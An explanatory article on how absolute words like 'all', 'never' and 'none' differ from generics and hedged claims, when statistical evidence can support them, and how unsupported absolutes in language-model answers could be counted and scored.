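# How language models handle always, never and none in empirical claims

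## What do "always", "never" and "none" claim that "usually" does not?

Large language models are computer systems that learn to produce text by training on very large collections of it. People use them, mostly through chatbots, to find out what research has shown in fields such as medicine, crime and education. The evidence in those fields usually supports a tendency, meaning that something holds more often than not, or more often than in a comparison group, but with exceptions. A model, like a human writer, can report such a tendency in words that leave no room for the exceptions, such as "all", "always", "never", "none", "no" and "every". These words are called absolutes.

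Most of the relevant research is about generics, which are weaker claims than absolutes. A generic is a general statement that doesn't specify how many or how often, such as "statins reduce heart attacks". It can be true despite exceptions, so findings about generics may not apply to absolutes.

Suppose doctors give a new drug to 100 people with back pain. After three months, 62 have improved, 38 have not, and nobody has reported a side effect. A summary of the trial might contain any of these six sentences, which differ in how much they claim.

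| Wording | What the speaker vouches for | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| All patients improve | Everyone who takes the drug gets better, inside the trial and outside it | One patient who does not; the trial already has 38 |
| Patients improve | Getting better is, in some sense, what patients on the drug do | No single patient, and it is unclear how many |
| Most patients improve | More than half of patients get better | A count in which half or fewer do |
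| Patients in the trial improved on average | The mean score of these 100 people rose | The trial's own records |
| The treatment may help | Benefit is possible | Very little, short of proof that the drug cannot work |
| No patient is harmed | The drug harms nobody who takes it | One harmed patient, anywhere |

"Improved on average" does not mean "most improved", though it is easy to hear it that way. If three patients out of ten gain 10 points each on a mobility scale and the other seven lose 1 point each, the average rises by 2.3 points while most of the group gets worse. "No patient is harmed" is as strong a claim as "all patients improve", though it sounds more modest. Even if a hundred people have no side effects, some of the next thousand might.

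### Quantifiers and counterexamples

A quantifier is a word for how many or how often, from none through some and most to all. Logicians treat it as a relation between two sets. Let A be the patients and B the people who improve. The truth conditions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Quantifiers* (2005) sets them out, come down to counting who falls where:

- All A are B: the number of As outside B is zero.
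- No A are B: the number of As inside B is zero.
- Some A are B: the number of As inside B is more than zero.
- Most A are B: more As lie inside B than outside it.

In the trial, 62 patients improved and 38 did not. "All patients improve" is false if even one patient does not, so it would also fail if the split were 99 to 1. "Most patients improve" requires only that more patients improve than not. It would still be true if one fewer patient had improved, making the split 61 to 39, and would become false only with twelve fewer, at 50 to 50. A single counterexample therefore refutes "all patients improve" but is almost no evidence about whether "most patients improve" is true. Even then, refuting "all patients improve" shows only that not all of them do, which is a much weaker claim than "none do".

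"Always", "never" and "usually" indicate how many occasions a claim covers, just as "all", "no" and "most" indicate how many people it covers. Linguists disagree about whether "most" in ordinary speech means exactly "more than half", but either view allows exceptions.

A quantifier also needs a domain, the set of things it ranges over, and a speaker can leave that set unstated. "All patients improved" may be true of one ward on one day and false of the whole hospital. Under modern truth conditions, "all the children in the trial improved" is true of a trial that enrolled no children, and so is "no child was harmed", because there is no child to serve as a counterexample. Aristotle instead read "all" as implying that the group has at least one member. Someone reading a drug summary for a sick child would presumably read it that way too, and assume that the trial included children.

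### Generics

Whether a generic (a generalization with no quantifier) sounds true does not depend simply on how many members of the group it fits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* collects the standard examples. "Ducks lay eggs" sounds true and "ducks are female" sounds wrong, although only mature female ducks lay eggs. People accept "ticks carry Lyme disease" when about 1% of ticks do, but resist "humans are right-handed" when over 90% of humans are. They also accept "mosquitoes carry malaria", for which *The Language of Generalization* (Tessler and Goodman, 2019) uses an intuitive prevalence (the share of a group that has the property) of 5%. So a generic cannot mean "all". It cannot mean "most" or "usually" either, since "books are usually paperbacks" is true and "books are paperbacks" is not.

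Tessler and Goodman still explain generics by prevalence. In their account, "some" is true when prevalence is above 0% and "most" when it is above 50%. A generic is also true above a threshold, but the listener does not know what the threshold is. If the listener considers every threshold equally likely, a prevalence of 50% exceeds half of the possible thresholds, 5% exceeds a twentieth of them and zero exceeds none. On hearing the generic, the listener therefore multiplies the prior probability of each prevalence by that prevalence. For egg-laying, the prior has two peaks, one at zero (mostly mammals) and one at about half (birds). The multiplication removes the peak at zero and leaves the listener with about half, which is correct for ducks. For being female, the listener already expected a prevalence of about half in nearly every species, and so learns nothing from "ducks are female".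 Malaria is rare or absent in other animals, so even a prevalence of 5% is informative.

This is one theory among several. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie holds that people generalise by default, and especially readily from striking or dangerous features. Her theory would explain generalisations about mosquitoes and ticks more directly.

People outside philosophy departments seem to share these verdicts less consistently when the property is rare. Tessler and Goodman asked 100 online participants to agree or disagree with thirty generics about animals. Participants endorsed the ones marked in advance as true at a rate of 0.93 and the false ones at 0.08, with a middle group at 0.38. Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024), in *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, gave textbook examples to 199 people. All of them accepted "Birds fly" and "Dogs bark", but acceptance ranged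 from 96% down to 47% for five sentences about rare and dangerous features, such as "Sharks attack bathers". Hermans, Schaeken and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?*, showed 175 students figures for invented groups of aliens and asked whether a generic was a justifiable conclusion. Prevalence in the group accounted for about 66% of the variation in their ratings, and the danger of the feature made almost no difference. The mosquito sentences prove that generics can be used at very low prevalence, but they are poor evidence that people normally use them that way when they have the numbers in front of them.

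Generics differ from a softer "all" in two ways. First, some generics have no exceptions. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025) put "Squares have four sides" at one end of a range that runs down to "Pit bulls attack children". Most of the 28 models they tested either mistook generics for universal statements or could not tell a default inference from a strict one. Second, a generic can fail where the absolute is true. Suppose all nine justices of the US Supreme Court have even social security numbers. "All Supreme Court justices have even social security numbers" is then true, yet people reject "Supreme Court justices have even social security numbers". Tessler and Goodman interpret the absolute as covering only the current justices, and the generic as also covering the next justice, whose number is as likely to be odd as even.

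Scientists write generics very often. Lemeire's *Why Use Generic Language in Science?* gives the example "Americans overestimate social class mobility". One American who judges mobility correctly does not refute that sentence, just as a penguin does not refute "birds can fly", an example from *Penguins Don't Fly* (Allaway, Hwang and colleagues, 2022). When a writer adds a quantifier, as in "most birds can fly", linguists generally no longer count the sentence as a generic, and readers can check it against a number.

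### Scope and confidence

Scope is how many cases, people, places and times a claim covers. Confidence is how certain the speaker makes the claim sound. Writers adjust confidence with hedges and boosters. In *Stance and engagement*, the linguist Hyland (2005) traced both through 240 research articles. Hedges, such as "possible", "might" and "perhaps", hold back full commitment to a statement, while boosters, such as "clearly", "obviously" and "demonstrate", express certainty in it.

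Neither kind of hedge changes how many people a sentence covers. "All patients may benefit" is hedged but still universal. It could mean that perhaps every patient benefits, or that each patient has some chance of benefiting, and both readings cover every patient. "In this trial, 62% improved" has no hedge and covers 100 people. Adding "may" to a finding that has been stretched too far makes the claim more tentative but no narrower.

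Breadth and certainty can change separately when studies are reported to the public. In *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024) paired 800 findings from papers with the versions that appeared in science news or on Twitter. One paper had found a correlation between fathers' conversations about weight and adolescents' dieting. The public version broadened the claim by changing fathers to parents and adolescents to kids, and it turned the correlation into a cause, but the word "could" made the claim less certain. Annotators with a degree in the relevant field judged the public version broader than the paper's in 49% of pairs. Tweets were broader than the paper far more often than news reports were (67% against 43%), yet certainty rose in the same share of pairs for both, 33%.

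These figures are tentative, partly because agreement between annotators was low, with a kappa of about 0.2 for both qualities (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The two qualities were also not clearly separated, because Wührl and colleagues counted "mainly observed for" as a mark of uncertainty, although those words limit how many cases a finding covers. They describe generalising as claiming that something is "always true", but the annotators only had to pick the broader of two sentences, and "parents" is broader than "fathers" without being an absolute. The 49% is therefore the rate at which human reporters overgeneralised, meaning that they claimed a wider scope than the wording of the paper they were reporting on allows.

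Labels in this field can also blur the distinction. *Generics in science communication*, a survey experiment from 2026, sorts research conclusions into bare generics, past-tense claims and hedged claims, and places "the study suggests that" followed by a generic in the hedged group. Earlier work had called such sentences hedged generics. The new label fits their reduced force, but the old one describes their scope better, because adding "the study suggests that" does not make a generic any less general.

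### Absolutes without the usual words

A claim can be absolute without using "all" or "always". "The drug works regardless of age" means that it works at every age, so one age group in which it fails refutes the claim. "At any dose", "whoever takes it" and "cannot cause" are also absolute, as is "the only treatment that helps", which implies that every other treatment fails. A claim can be absolute in one respect but not in others. "The drug works regardless of age" covers every age but is only a generalization about patients, since some people of each age may not benefit.

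"There is no evidence that the drug harms the liver" is easier to misread. Its "no" applies to the evidence rather than to livers, so taken literally it is a universal claim about research, and a single study with relevant evidence would refute it. It is also true if nobody has looked. A listener can easily mistake it for "the drug does not harm the liver", a far stronger claim about patients that the speaker never made.

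A sentence can also contain a universal word without making a universal claim. "Not all patients improve" and "all but ten improved" both allow exceptions. In "No doubt it helps", the "no" is only a booster, a word that expresses confidence.

### Where absolutes belong

Many absolute claims are justified. "Triangles always have three sides" is true by definition, and no survey could find an exception, because a figure with four sides would not be a triangle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes a mathematical example from the philosopher David Lewis, that when m and n are positive integers, mⁿ can always be computed by successive multiplication. A sentence that looks like a finding can also be true by definition. "All responders improved" must be true if a responder is defined as a patient who improved, but it then gives the reader no information about the drug.

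Complete counts, by contrast, are claims about the world. "None of the 100 patients reported a side effect" is an absolute claim about a closed list that somebody has checked. The records may contain a mistake, but the claim covers only the patients in them. If the sentence is changed to the present tense and the number is dropped, as in "patients report no side effects", it becomes a generalisation about people whom nobody has examined.

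The last large group is instructions. "Never mix these drugs" is a rule, and a patient who mixes them breaks it without making it false. A rule like this normally rests on an empirical claim, which may only describe a tendency. If the combination kills one person in a thousand, "never mix them" is sound advice, but "mixing them is always fatal" is false. Generics can state rules too. "Bishops move diagonally" describes what chess permits, even if a player moves one incorrectly, and "boys don't cry" is usually a demand, not an observation. Some sentences, such as "Doctors never prescribe these two drugs together", could either state a rule or describe what doctors do. If it is a description, one such prescription refutes it.

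## When can evidence support an "always", a "never" or a "none"?

The surest way to support an absolute claim about people is to check every case it covers. Most absolute claims about medicine or education also cover people nobody has examined, so the evidence for these claims comes from a sample. A sample with no exceptions does not prove the claim, but it limits how common exceptions can be.

### What zero events in a sample can rule out

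Suppose a side effect strikes each patient independently with the same probability p. One patient escapes it with probability 1 − p, and n patients all escape it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the more surprising it would be for all n to escape. Statisticians usually draw the line at the rate for which that would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n. This result, called the rule of three, means that after no events in n cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

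A trial in which none of 300 patients has the side effect is therefore compatible with a true rate of 1 in 100. At exactly that rate, about one in twenty trials of this size would find no cases. The back-pain trial described earlier, with 100 patients and no side effects, is compatible with a rate as high as 3 in 100. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 patients, and no sample size brings it to zero. The same arithmetic applies to "all". If all 300 patients improve, the true improvement rate could be as low as 99%.

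The limit is an upper bound, and the true rate may be far below it. Drug-safety staff also use the rule to assign a frequency to side effects that are found only after a drug goes on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make a side effect seem more common than it is. The upper bound is higher for subgroups because they are smaller. If 30 of the 300 patients are over 80, the trial can't rule out a rate of about 1 in 10 among them, so "no side effects at any age" has much weaker support than the total of 300 suggests.

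All of this accounts only for chance. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds the questions of how thoroughly researchers looked for harm and how long they followed patients. Three months of follow-up cannot support "never" for a harm that takes ten years to appear, however many patients took part. Some researchers state these limits in their reports. *Early clinical experience with a novel automated fecal management system*, a retrospective hospital study, gives upper bounds of 3/n for complications that did not occur and notes that these do not establish a true rate of zero.

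The rule of three also assumes that the sample is a tiny part of the population, so it understates how well a nearly complete count supports "none". *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city where nobody reports a burglary, which is stronger evidence that there were none if 99% of residents answered than if 10% did. In a town of 10,000 households, 9,900 truthful reports of no burglary leave at most 100 possible exceptions, though the households that didn't answer may be the ones that were burgled.

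Knowing how something works can support an absolute better than any sample could. A writer can say that no one survives beheading without citing a trial, because physiologists know why a brain cannot work without blood. Theories of how drugs, lessons or prison sentences affect people are rarely that strong.

### Average effects and individual patients

Even a large, well-run trial usually measures an average effect. Suppose a treatment cuts the ten-year risk of a heart attack from 4% to 3%. On the simplest reading, of every 100 people treated, one avoids a heart attack because of the treatment, three have one despite it, and 96 would not have had one anyway. The generic claim "the treatment reduces heart attacks" is a fair report of this result. "Everyone who takes it avoids a heart attack" is false, and "everyone who takes it is better off" goes beyond what the trial measured.

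The "one in 100" is a net figure. In a group of 100 people, the treatment might prevent all four heart attacks that would otherwise have happened and cause heart attacks in three other people. The trial would still record a rate of 4% without treatment and 3% with it. So the treatment could prevent heart attacks in anywhere from 1% to 4% of people and cause them in anywhere from zero to 3%. Huang, Fang and colleagues (2017) make the general point in *Inequality in treatment benefits* that a trial can put bounds on the fraction of patients who benefit but usually cannot determine the exact fraction.

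In *Personal perils*, Senn (2018) discusses a trial of more than 3,000 patients with an inflamed and eroded gullet. Within eight weeks, esomeprazole healed 92.1% of the patients who took it, and pantoprazole healed 87.3%. Senn describes two extreme possibilities that fit these results equally well. Esomeprazole might heal everyone whom pantoprazole would heal, plus another 4.8% of patients. Or 12.7% of patients might heal only on esomeprazole and 7.9% only on pantoprazole, in which case "esomeprazole works at least as well for every patient" would be false for about one patient in thirteen. The trial cannot distinguish the two possibilities because each patient took only one of the drugs.

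People often read the number needed to treat as a count of the patients who benefit. Nicholas Schork did so in a 2015 *Nature* comment that Senn criticizes, concluding that even the best of the ten drugs with the highest US sales helps only one user in four, and the worst only one in 25. Those shares could be far too low. As Sander Greenland pointed out in reply to Senn, every patient may have gained something while only a few reached the threshold that the trial counted, such as surviving for five years. An average effect therefore does not show that everyone benefits, but it does not rule that out either, unless "benefit" means reaching that threshold.

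Whether a treatment works for everyone is a different question from whether it always works, and researchers can separate the two only by treating the same people repeatedly. Senn (2018), in *Statistical pitfalls of personalized medicine*, imagines a headache trial in which 60% of people who take paracetamol are free of pain after two hours, against 50% on a placebo. The figures would be the same whether paracetamol worked for every participant on 60% of occasions or for 60% of participants on every occasion. In another trial, doctors gave 71 patients two different doses. Fourteen responded only to the higher dose, as one might expect, but eight responded only to the lower one. Senn attributes this to variation in response from one occasion to the next.

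Patients with different starting risks also benefit by different amounts, even if a treatment reduces risk by the same proportion for all of them. Statins lower the risk of heart attacks and strokes by about 20% across a wide range of starting risks. Root and Smeeth (2017), in *NNTs and NNHs*, calculate that doctors would have to treat 500 people for ten years to prevent one such event if the starting risk is 1%, but only 25 if it is 20%. The generic claim "statins reduce heart attacks" covers both groups.

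### Variation between settings

A treatment's average effect can differ from one hospital or country to the next. Researchers who combine studies in a meta-analysis estimate the mean effect across studies (the pooled effect) and how widely the true effects spread around it. Suppose the pooled effect is −0.20, on a scale where negative values mean fewer symptoms, and the standard deviation between studies is 0.15. Zero is then 0.20/0.15, or 1.33, standard deviations above the mean. If the true effects follow a normal distribution, about 9% of them are above zero, so the treatment would make symptoms worse on average in about 9% of settings. These figures support the claim that the treatment reduces symptoms in most settings, but not that it does so in every setting.

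That calculation ignores the uncertainty in the pooled mean. A prediction interval includes it. This is the range in which the true effect should fall in 95% of similar settings:

pooled effect ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here τ is the standard deviation between studies, SE is the standard error of the pooled effect, and t is a multiplier close to 2 when there are many studies and larger when there are few. With ten studies and an SE of 0.06, the share of settings with a reversed effect rises from 9% to about 12%.

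Reversals of this kind are hard to exclude in practice. In *Plea for routinely presenting prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, IntHout, Ioannidis and colleagues (2016) examined 479 meta-analyses from Cochrane, which publishes reviews of health research. All had a statistically significant average effect and some variation between studies. The prediction interval included zero in 72.4% of them, and in 20.3% it included an effect as large as the average but in the opposite direction. For example, steroids for nasal polyps reduced symptoms by 0.51 standard deviations on average across seven trials, but the estimated probability of no benefit or of harm in a new setting was 14.7%. An interval can include zero merely because the studies are few and small, so the 72.4% is not the share of treatments that fail somewhere.

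The normality assumption may also be wrong. A normal distribution has a tail on each side, so it implies some reversed effects whatever the mean is. Replication Index's *Why Most Meta-Analyses (in Psychology) Could Be False* (2026) points out that with a mean of zero, half of all true effects would contradict the theory under test, and treats this as a reason to doubt the assumption before doubting the theory. The 9% depends on the same assumption. If half of all settings had an effect of −0.05 and the other half −0.35, the mean would still be −0.20 and the standard deviation 0.15, but no setting would have a reversed effect. The 9% is a good reason not to write "in every setting", but it is weak evidence that harmful settings exist.

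Meta-analyses can support a quantifier such as "most" more directly. Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, propose reporting the share of settings in which a treatment helps or harms by enough to matter. For exercise programmes after heart failure, they estimate a meaningful gain in quality of life in 65.2% of settings, a trivial difference in 32.2% and a meaningful loss in 2.6%. The last figure could be anywhere from 0.1% to 9.1%, depending on how much the true effects vary. Across that range, the share with a meaningful gain is at least 60%, so "most" is still accurate.

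### When the claim is "no effect"

Sometimes "there is no evidence" means only that nobody has looked. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) recommend checking for this first.

Often studies exist, but their results are not statistically significant. Suppose a trial finds a risk ratio of 0.80, meaning that the treated group had 80% of the risk of the untreated group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.16. The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the result is not significant. The data are compatible with a large benefit, no effect or a modest harm, so they do not show that the treatment doesn't work. If 40 in 1,000 untreated people have the event, the best estimate for treated people is 32 in 1,000, and the interval runs from 22 to 46. If a trial four times the size found the same ratio, the interval would shrink to roughly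 0.66 to 0.96, and the benefit would be statistically significant.

Altman and Bland describe a trial that made this mistake. Its researchers compared two treatments for bleeding veins in 100 patients, although they had calculated that they needed 1,800. Even if a worthwhile difference existed, the trial had only a 5% chance of a significant result. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the confidence interval included a difference of up to 20 percentage points in cure rates. This mistake can lead to avoidable deaths. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks found a significant effect, but the combined trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths. According to Altman and Bland, the individual non-significant results long delayed recognition of the drugs' value.

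Researchers can show that an effect is too small to matter, but they have to test for it deliberately. In equivalence testing, they first choose margins, the smallest decrease and the smallest increase they would care about, such as risk ratios of 0.80 and 1.25. They then run two tests, one to reject a true ratio of 0.80 or lower and one to reject a true ratio of 1.25 or higher. Both tests reject at the 5% level when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the margins. An interval from 0.55 to 1.16 fails because it extends below 0.80.

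In a review of midwife care, women who saw the same midwife or team throughout pregnancy had caesarean sections at 0.91 times the rate of other women, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 0.99. The interval excludes 1, so "no effect" is wrong. But Siemens and colleagues use 0.80 and 1.25 as the limits of a relevant effect, and the whole interval falls between them, so "no meaningful average effect" is right by those margins. They concede that the margins are somewhat arbitrary, and the choice matters a great deal. If 30 births in 100 were by caesarean, a ratio of 0.91 would mean almost three fewer, which many people would consider worth having. The result is also an average, and Siemens and colleagues still expect a relevant benefit in about 9% of settings.

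### How GRADE ties wording to evidence

Reviewers of medical research have a standard system for deciding how firmly to word a finding. It is called GRADE, for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, describe four levels of certainty and five grounds for assessing them: risk of bias, inconsistency between studies, indirectness, imprecision and publication bias. Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2019), in *GRADE guidelines 26*, match each level to a form of words. These are some of the options:

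| Certainty | Moderate effect | Trivial effect or none |
|---|---|---|
| High | X reduces the outcome | X results in little to no difference |
| Moderate | X probably reduces the outcome | X probably results in little to no difference |
| Low | X may reduce the outcome | X may result in little to no difference |
| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain | The evidence is very uncertain |

Reviewers judge the size of the effect from the best estimate alone and use the width of the confidence interval to help judge certainty. For the risk ratio of 0.80, if they considered the reduction important and the certainty low, they would write "the treatment may reduce the risk". This avoids turning a non-significant result into "no effect", but the method can also suggest little or no effect when the data don't rule out an important one. In one of Santesso and colleagues' examples, a gain of 1 point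 in quality of life matters, and the estimate is 0.3 with an interval from −1.8 to 2.3. The recommended wording is "may have little to no effect", although the data would fail an equivalence test by a wide margin.

When Santesso and colleagues surveyed people who write or use reviews, between 35% and 40% found the negative wording "does not reduce" unacceptable for a result close to zero, compared with 20% for "little to no difference", though both wordings remain permitted.

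Published reviews sometimes leave out the uncertainty. *Beyond statistical significance* examined 2,337 Cochrane reviews and found 139 cases in which reviewers stressed a difference that was not significant. In 26.6% of those cases, the reviewers made "absolute claims", the paper's term for claims that don't acknowledge statistical uncertainty. "Absolute" here describes the reviewers' confidence, so such a claim need not contain "all" or "never".

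GRADE's wording also focuses on confidence. Its wording for high-certainty evidence is a generic, "X reduces the outcome", and even the best evidence does not upgrade it to "X always reduces the outcome". Reviewers do consider scope, lowering the certainty when studies disagree (inconsistency) or when the people studied differ from the people in question (indirectness). But this makes the sentence more tentative without changing whom it covers. If the only evidence about a drug for children comes from good trials in adults, "the drug probably reduces pain in children" expresses less confidence, while "the drug reduces pain in adults" narrows the scope to the people studied.

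## How can unsupported absolutes in model output be counted?

No published benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) appears to count explicit absolutes in model answers and check them against evidence. The closest attempts measure something broader. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) had 18 models write paragraphs about scientific concepts so they could measure overclaiming, which they define to include overstated scope. They had no dedicated metric for it, so they measured how certain the paragraphs sounded. How often models make unsupported absolute claims is therefore unknown, but researchers have already tried most of the steps needed to measure it.

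### From questions to scored claims

The first step is to collect questions that people actually ask, in their own words, because the wording affects the answer. "Does this drug always work?" invites "not always", while "Does this drug work?" invites a yes with no quantifier. A question set full of "always" would reveal little about ordinary use.

Each question should go to the model several times, because the answers vary. Setting the temperature (the amount of randomness in the choice of words) to zero doesn't prevent this. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes a test case in which nine of ten runs agreed, but three more runs six days later all gave the opposite answer. Answers to the same question also tend to share mistakes, so five answers to each of 30 questions provide less information than one answer to each of 150. Mohammadi allows for this by keeping the five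 answers to a case together when estimating the margin of error.

The coder next splits the answers into single empirical claims. Suppose the back-pain trial described earlier, in which 62 of 100 patients improved and none reported a side effect, enrolled only people aged 30 to 60. A model with access to the trial produces this answer: "Some patients in the trial improved. Patients improve regardless of age, and the drug probably never causes side effects. Never take it with alcohol." The last sentence is an instruction, so the coder sets it aside, which leaves three claims.

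| Claim | Whom it covers | Quantifier | Confidence | What the trial supports | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some patients in the trial improved | The 100 patients | Some | Plain | 62 of 100 improved | Too weak |
| Patients improve regardless of age | Patients of every age | Absolute for age, none for patients | Plain | Most improved, aged 30 to 60 | Too broad |
| The drug probably never causes side effects | Everyone who takes it | Never | Hedged | No cases in 100; the rate could be as high as 3% | Too broad |

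Carelessly splitting a model's output into claims can create absolutes the model never wrote. "Every patient who finished the course improved" becomes a much broader claim if the coder shortens it to "every patient improved". Coders also have to decide which sentences count as claims, and the annotators who worked with Abu Ahmad and colleagues struggled to agree on which scientific claims were worth checking.

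Coders counting absolutes need to record quantifier and confidence in separate columns. *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025) separates them, with one field for the type of quantifier (universal, existential or partial) and others for hedges and for the speaker's confidence. However, its list of hedges includes "many", "often" and "sometimes", which describe how much a claim covers rather than how confident the speaker is. The quantifier column also needs a value for "no quantifier", or coders may record "statins reduce heart attacks" as a claim about all patients.

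Someone then has to work out the strongest claim the evidence supports, ideally before reading the model's answer, so that its wording doesn't sway the judgement. An absolute in the answer counts as unsupported if it goes further than that claim.

Verdicts of "too weak" matter because a model that answered "some people may benefit" to everything would get a perfect score if only overly broad claims were penalised. The two kinds of error also need separate totals, since they would cancel out in an average. In Mohammadi's study, which counts both, two models were given reference material that covered only some parts of a three-part question. The smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, made unsupported claims about 90% of the parts that the material did not cover. Adding one sentence telling it to stick to the material cut this to 6%, but the share of covered parts that it failed to answer rose from 1%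 to 7%.

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) do something similar for confidence in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*. They use an answer's wording to estimate how likely different readers would think it is to be right, then calculate how much the truth would surprise those readers. Both confidently worded wrong answers and tentatively worded right answers are penalized, but the wrong answers score worse (2.93 against 0.55 in one comparison, where lower is better).

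Generics are hard to score this way because they have no fixed place in the order from "some" to "all". A coder can still judge whether a generic fairly reflects the evidence, but should count those judgments separately from the absolutes.

### Word lists

The easiest way to find absolutes is to search for the words. The best-known list comes from a psychology paper, *In an Absolute State* (Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone, 2018), which tested whether people with anxiety or depression use more absolute language. Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone thought of more than 300 candidate words, kept the 22 most common in pilot data, and asked two clinical psychologists and three linguists to classify them. The experts rejected "anything", "need" and "needed", which left 19 words. These made up 0.97% of the words in ordinary internet forums, 1.45% in forums about anxiety or depression and 1.80% in forums about suicidal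 thoughts. The researchers counted them with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program whose 2022 version has its own "all-or-none" category, with words such as "all" and "never".

A list like this can detect a difference between large groups of writers, but it is much less reliable for single claims. It misses phrases such as "regardless of age" and "at any dose". It also flags "not always", idioms such as "after all", and quotations that the writer goes on to reject. The list of 19 includes "definitely", which is only a booster. The experts agreed on 96% of their classifications, but they judged isolated words rather than sentences.

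Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone subtracted common false positives, such as "not completely", "almost completely" and "hello everyone", and assumed that the remaining ones were equally common in every group. That assumption could easily fail when comparing language models. A model whose output often includes "this does not work for everyone" could score as more absolutist than a model whose output never includes exceptions. In *Is LIWC reliable, efficient, and effective*, which concerns forensic and security work, Hunter and Grant conclude that LIWC cannot be relied on for accuracy without considerable manual analysis, which removes much of its speed advantage.

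Counting absolutes with a word list can produce large errors. Suppose 200 of 4,000 claims contain an absolute, and the list flags 300 claims, 120 of which contain one. The list would wrongly flag 180 claims and miss 80.

| | Contains an absolute | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the list | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 3,620 | 3,700 |
| Total | 200 | 3,800 | 4,000 |

The list's precision, the share of flagged claims that contain an absolute, is 120/300, or 40%. Its recall, the share of absolutes that it finds, is 120/200, or 60%. Reporting the raw number of flags would overstate the number of absolutes by half, as 300 instead of 200.

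Checking the 300 flagged claims by hand would remove the false alarms but would not recover the 80 absolutes that the list missed, which may be unsupported more or less often than the 120 it found. Suppose 120 of all 200 absolutes, or 60%, are unsupported. Between 40 and 120 of these could be among the 120 absolutes that the list found, so a researcher who checked only those could conclude that anywhere from 33% to 100% of absolutes are unsupported.

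Reading a random sample of the unflagged claims would help. A coder who read 370 of the 3,700 would expect to find about eight absolutes, which scales up to about 80 in the full set. An estimate based on eight cases is imprecise, but it would be enough to show that the list missed many absolutes.

### Why the denominator matters

In the same invented example, the 120 unsupported absolutes make up 3% of all claims but 60% of absolutes. The two figures are linked:

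unsupported absolutes / all claims = (absolutes / all claims) × (unsupported absolutes / absolutes)

3% = 5% × 60%

"Only 3% of the model's claims are unsupported absolutes" and "most of the model's absolutes are unsupported" can both be accurate descriptions of the same output, because the first counts unsupported absolutes as a share of all claims and the second as a share of absolutes. Readers can use the first to estimate how often they will meet such a claim, and the second to judge how far to trust an "always" when they see one.

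The choice of denominator can also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a second model makes 4,000 claims, including 100 absolutes, of which 80 are unsupported. It does better than the first model by share of claims (2% against 3%) because it uses absolutes less often, but worse by share of absolutes (80% against 60%) because it uses them less selectively.

Counting answers instead of claims gives another figure. If the first model's 4,000 claims come from 500 answers and no answer has more than one unsupported absolute, 24% of answers contain one. If the unsupported absolutes come in groups of four, 6% do. Psychologists usually divide the number of absolutist words by the total number of words. *Absolutist word usage in spoken language as a marker of depression*, which uses a German translation of the 19-word list, does this for transcripts of people talking about their mood. With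 this measure, padding a chatbot's answers to twice their length could halve its score.

The rate of excessive caution needs its own denominator, which is the number of claims for which the evidence would support an absolute. The first model made 80 supported absolute claims. If the evidence would have justified an absolute in 160 claims, the model was too cautious in the other 80, which is half of those 160 but only 2% of all its claims.

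The smaller denominator also gives a less precise estimate. If the claims were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about half a percentage point for the 3% estimate and about seven points for the 60% estimate. Claims from the same answer are not independent, so the real margins would probably be wider.

### Human coders and model judges

People can recognise that "regardless of age" is absolute and "not always" isn't, but they are slow. At three minutes a claim, one person would need 200 hours to code 4,000 claims, and a study needs at least two people to code the same claims to check whether their judgements agree.

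The percentage of claims on which two coders agree is a poor measure when absolutes are rare. In the invented example, the word list agrees with the correct coding on 93.5% of claims. A list that flagged nothing at all would do better, at 95%. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The list flags 7.5% of claims, and 5% of all claims contain an absolute, so chance alone would produce agreement on 88.25% of them. Kappa is (0.935 − 0.8825) / (1 − 0.8825), or about 0.45. Kappa is zero for the list that flags nothing.

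Human coders do not always do much better. Wührl and colleagues' annotators, who compared the generality of paired sentences, reached a kappa of only about 0.2. Spotting an explicit "all" should be easier, since the word is on the page. To measure confidence, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (*Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, 2024) had 14 coders rate how assertive 800 texts were, and individual coders' ratings correlated with the average at about 0.7. The researchers then trained a version of GPT-4o on these ratings, and its error was less than half that of earlier automatic methods. In a separate survey of 467 Americans, its scores correlated fairly well with people's ratings overall (0.59) but hardly at all for explanations written to sound unassertive (0.05). The model also measures only confidence, so it could not replace a coder who records quantifiers.

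Many researchers now use language models as judges, which is cheaper than using people. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 of these judges in *Reliability without Validity*. One test was MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers that human experts have compared. The judges' raw agreement with the experts was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than their kappa, so 85% agreement corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. A judge's rank could also change a great deal between tests. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, which uses questions with objectively correct answers.

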